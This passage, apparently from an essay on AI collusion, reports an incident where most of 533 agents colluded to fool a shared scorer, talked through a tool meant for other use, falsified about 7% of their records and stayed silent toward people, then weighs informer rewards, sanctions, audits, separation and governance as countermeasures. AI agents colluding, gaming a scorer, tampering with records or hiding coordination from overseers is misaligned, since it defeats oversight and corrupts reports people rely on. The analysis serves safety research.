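The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none of those agents did. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so is about six in a million. Their silence must have had common causes, or each agent's chance of alerting people must have been far below 1%.

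### What the incident says about opposed systems

These agents weren't rivals, since one agent's success didn't lower another's score and nobody had offered them a reward for exposing misconduct. Nearly all of them were trying to fool the same scorer. About 95% were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had sometimes been trained to work with others, which may explain why they followed requests so readily, but the investigators didn't examine this.

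The incident therefore can't show that a prosecutor and a defender with opposite rewards would conspire. But it does cast doubt on some of the protections Drexler lists. Having many parties didn't help when they were alike and the plot could proceed without those who refused. OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to communicate through a tool provided for another purpose. Any plan that depends on restricting communication has to anticipate such channels, even among systems that start with opposed aims.

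The investigation itself used AI to check AI. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. They also warned that its summaries may make the agents look more coordinated than they were.

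A more relevant experiment would use agents from different companies, give them opposed scores, and reward any that reported the others. Drexler's position would be much harder to defend if the agents still colluded. If they reported one another, that would be encouraging for systems of about this strength, though Yudkowsky's forecast concerns stronger ones.

### Rewarding and protecting informers

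Idowu and colleagues suggest ways to adapt five anti-cartel measures to collusion between AI systems: leniency for informers, sanctions, audits, changes to the market and outside governance. They didn't test the suggestions themselves.

Under leniency programmes, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. An AI platform could similarly protect the first agent to report a conspiracy and give later informers less protection.

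In the repeated game, what an informer receives in later rounds can matter more than the reward for informing. If colluding pays 4 a round (c), informing pays 10 once (b), and the informer gets 0 in each later round (d), the threshold value of δ for collusion is 0.6. Guaranteeing the informer 3 in every later round raises the threshold to 0.86. Achieving this through the reward alone would require raising b from 10 to 28. If the guarantee is at least 4, informing is better for any δ below 1, because the informer collects the reward and then does at least as well as it would have by colluding.

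Banerjee proposed a rule of this kind for pricing programs in 2023. If one seller cuts its price and the others then cut theirs to punish it, the regulator makes up the first seller's lost revenue. In theory, all the sellers hurry to cut prices first, so competition returns and the regulator never has to pay. For AI overseers, the equivalent would be a promise that an AI that informs on the others would keep its role and resources, and people would have to make that promise believable to a system they don't trust.

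Generous rewards also encourage false accusations. If a confirmed report earns 40 and a rejected one loses 10, an agent gains on average by reporting any suspicion with more than a 20% chance of being confirmed. Raising the penalty to 40 increases that threshold to 50%. Human informers can hand over emails and documents, but an AI may offer only a summary or a probability that nobody can easily check.

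Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. If the informer gets 40 and the exposed party loses 10, two agents that swap roles gain an average of 15 each per report. They gain nothing once the exposed party loses at least as much as the informer gets, but a penalty that large also makes every mistaken conviction more harmful.

Another difficulty is that an AI may not know it is colluding. The pricing programs learned that high prices earned more, but they had no concept of a cartel and so could not have confessed to one. For such cases, Idowu and colleagues suggest separate "shadow" agents that don't compete and are rewarded only for detecting collusion. These agents would need their own safeguards against joining the collusion.

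### Sanctions, audits and separation

A sanction could reduce an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from the system. How well it deters collusion depends on the chance of detection. If people catch collusion in one round out of ten, the penalty has to exceed 40 to cancel a gain of 4 per round. If a chance at a huge prize raises the gain to 104 per round, the penalty has to exceed 1,040. Shutting an agent down may be the largest penalty available, but some agents in the July incident were willing to end their own runs.

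It may also be unclear whom to punish. Collusion can emerge from the behaviour of a whole group, and investigators may be unable to trace it to one agent or one part of an agent's training. A developer could change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a copy whose parameters differ by 1%, and say nobody has settled when a modified version of a punished agent counts as a new agent.

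Auditing a sample of rounds can make collusion more likely to be detected. Suppose people inspect a random 5% of rounds and recognise collusion in half of the inspected rounds where it occurs. Their chance of catching it is 2.5% in any one round, but about 92% over 100 rounds of collusion. Random timing also stops agents from behaving well only when they expect an inspection. Auditors still have to distinguish collusion from shared error. Language models can also exchange information in ordinary text without an overseer detecting it, or simply fail to report one another, so a conversation that looks harmless may still involve collusion.

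Audits depend on accurate records too. In the July incident, the agents had falsified at least one entry in about 7% of their records. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. Developers need to keep the records where the agents can't alter them.

Market design aims to prevent collusion. Designers could use single sealed bids, show each agent different information, change agents' partners often, or bring in models from other companies. This is close to Drexler's advice, and it has an advantage over rewards and penalties when the prize for colluding is very large, because an agent that can't find a partner can't collude, however much it wants to. But agents may need to share information to do useful work, and a rule that keeps them from talking to each other could make it harder for an informer to reach anyone.

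Governance lets people outside the system intervene. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that works to improve the agents' performance shouldn't set the threshold for detecting collusion, and that operators should be able to freeze the whole system. Operators can do this without working out which agent is guilty, but they have to learn of the problem in time. Some of the agents in July that thought about reporting what they had seen said that it wasn't their task, or that they had nobody to tell. Developers could give every agent a channel to a human and an instruction to use it, then plant a fake conspiracy to see how many agents report it.
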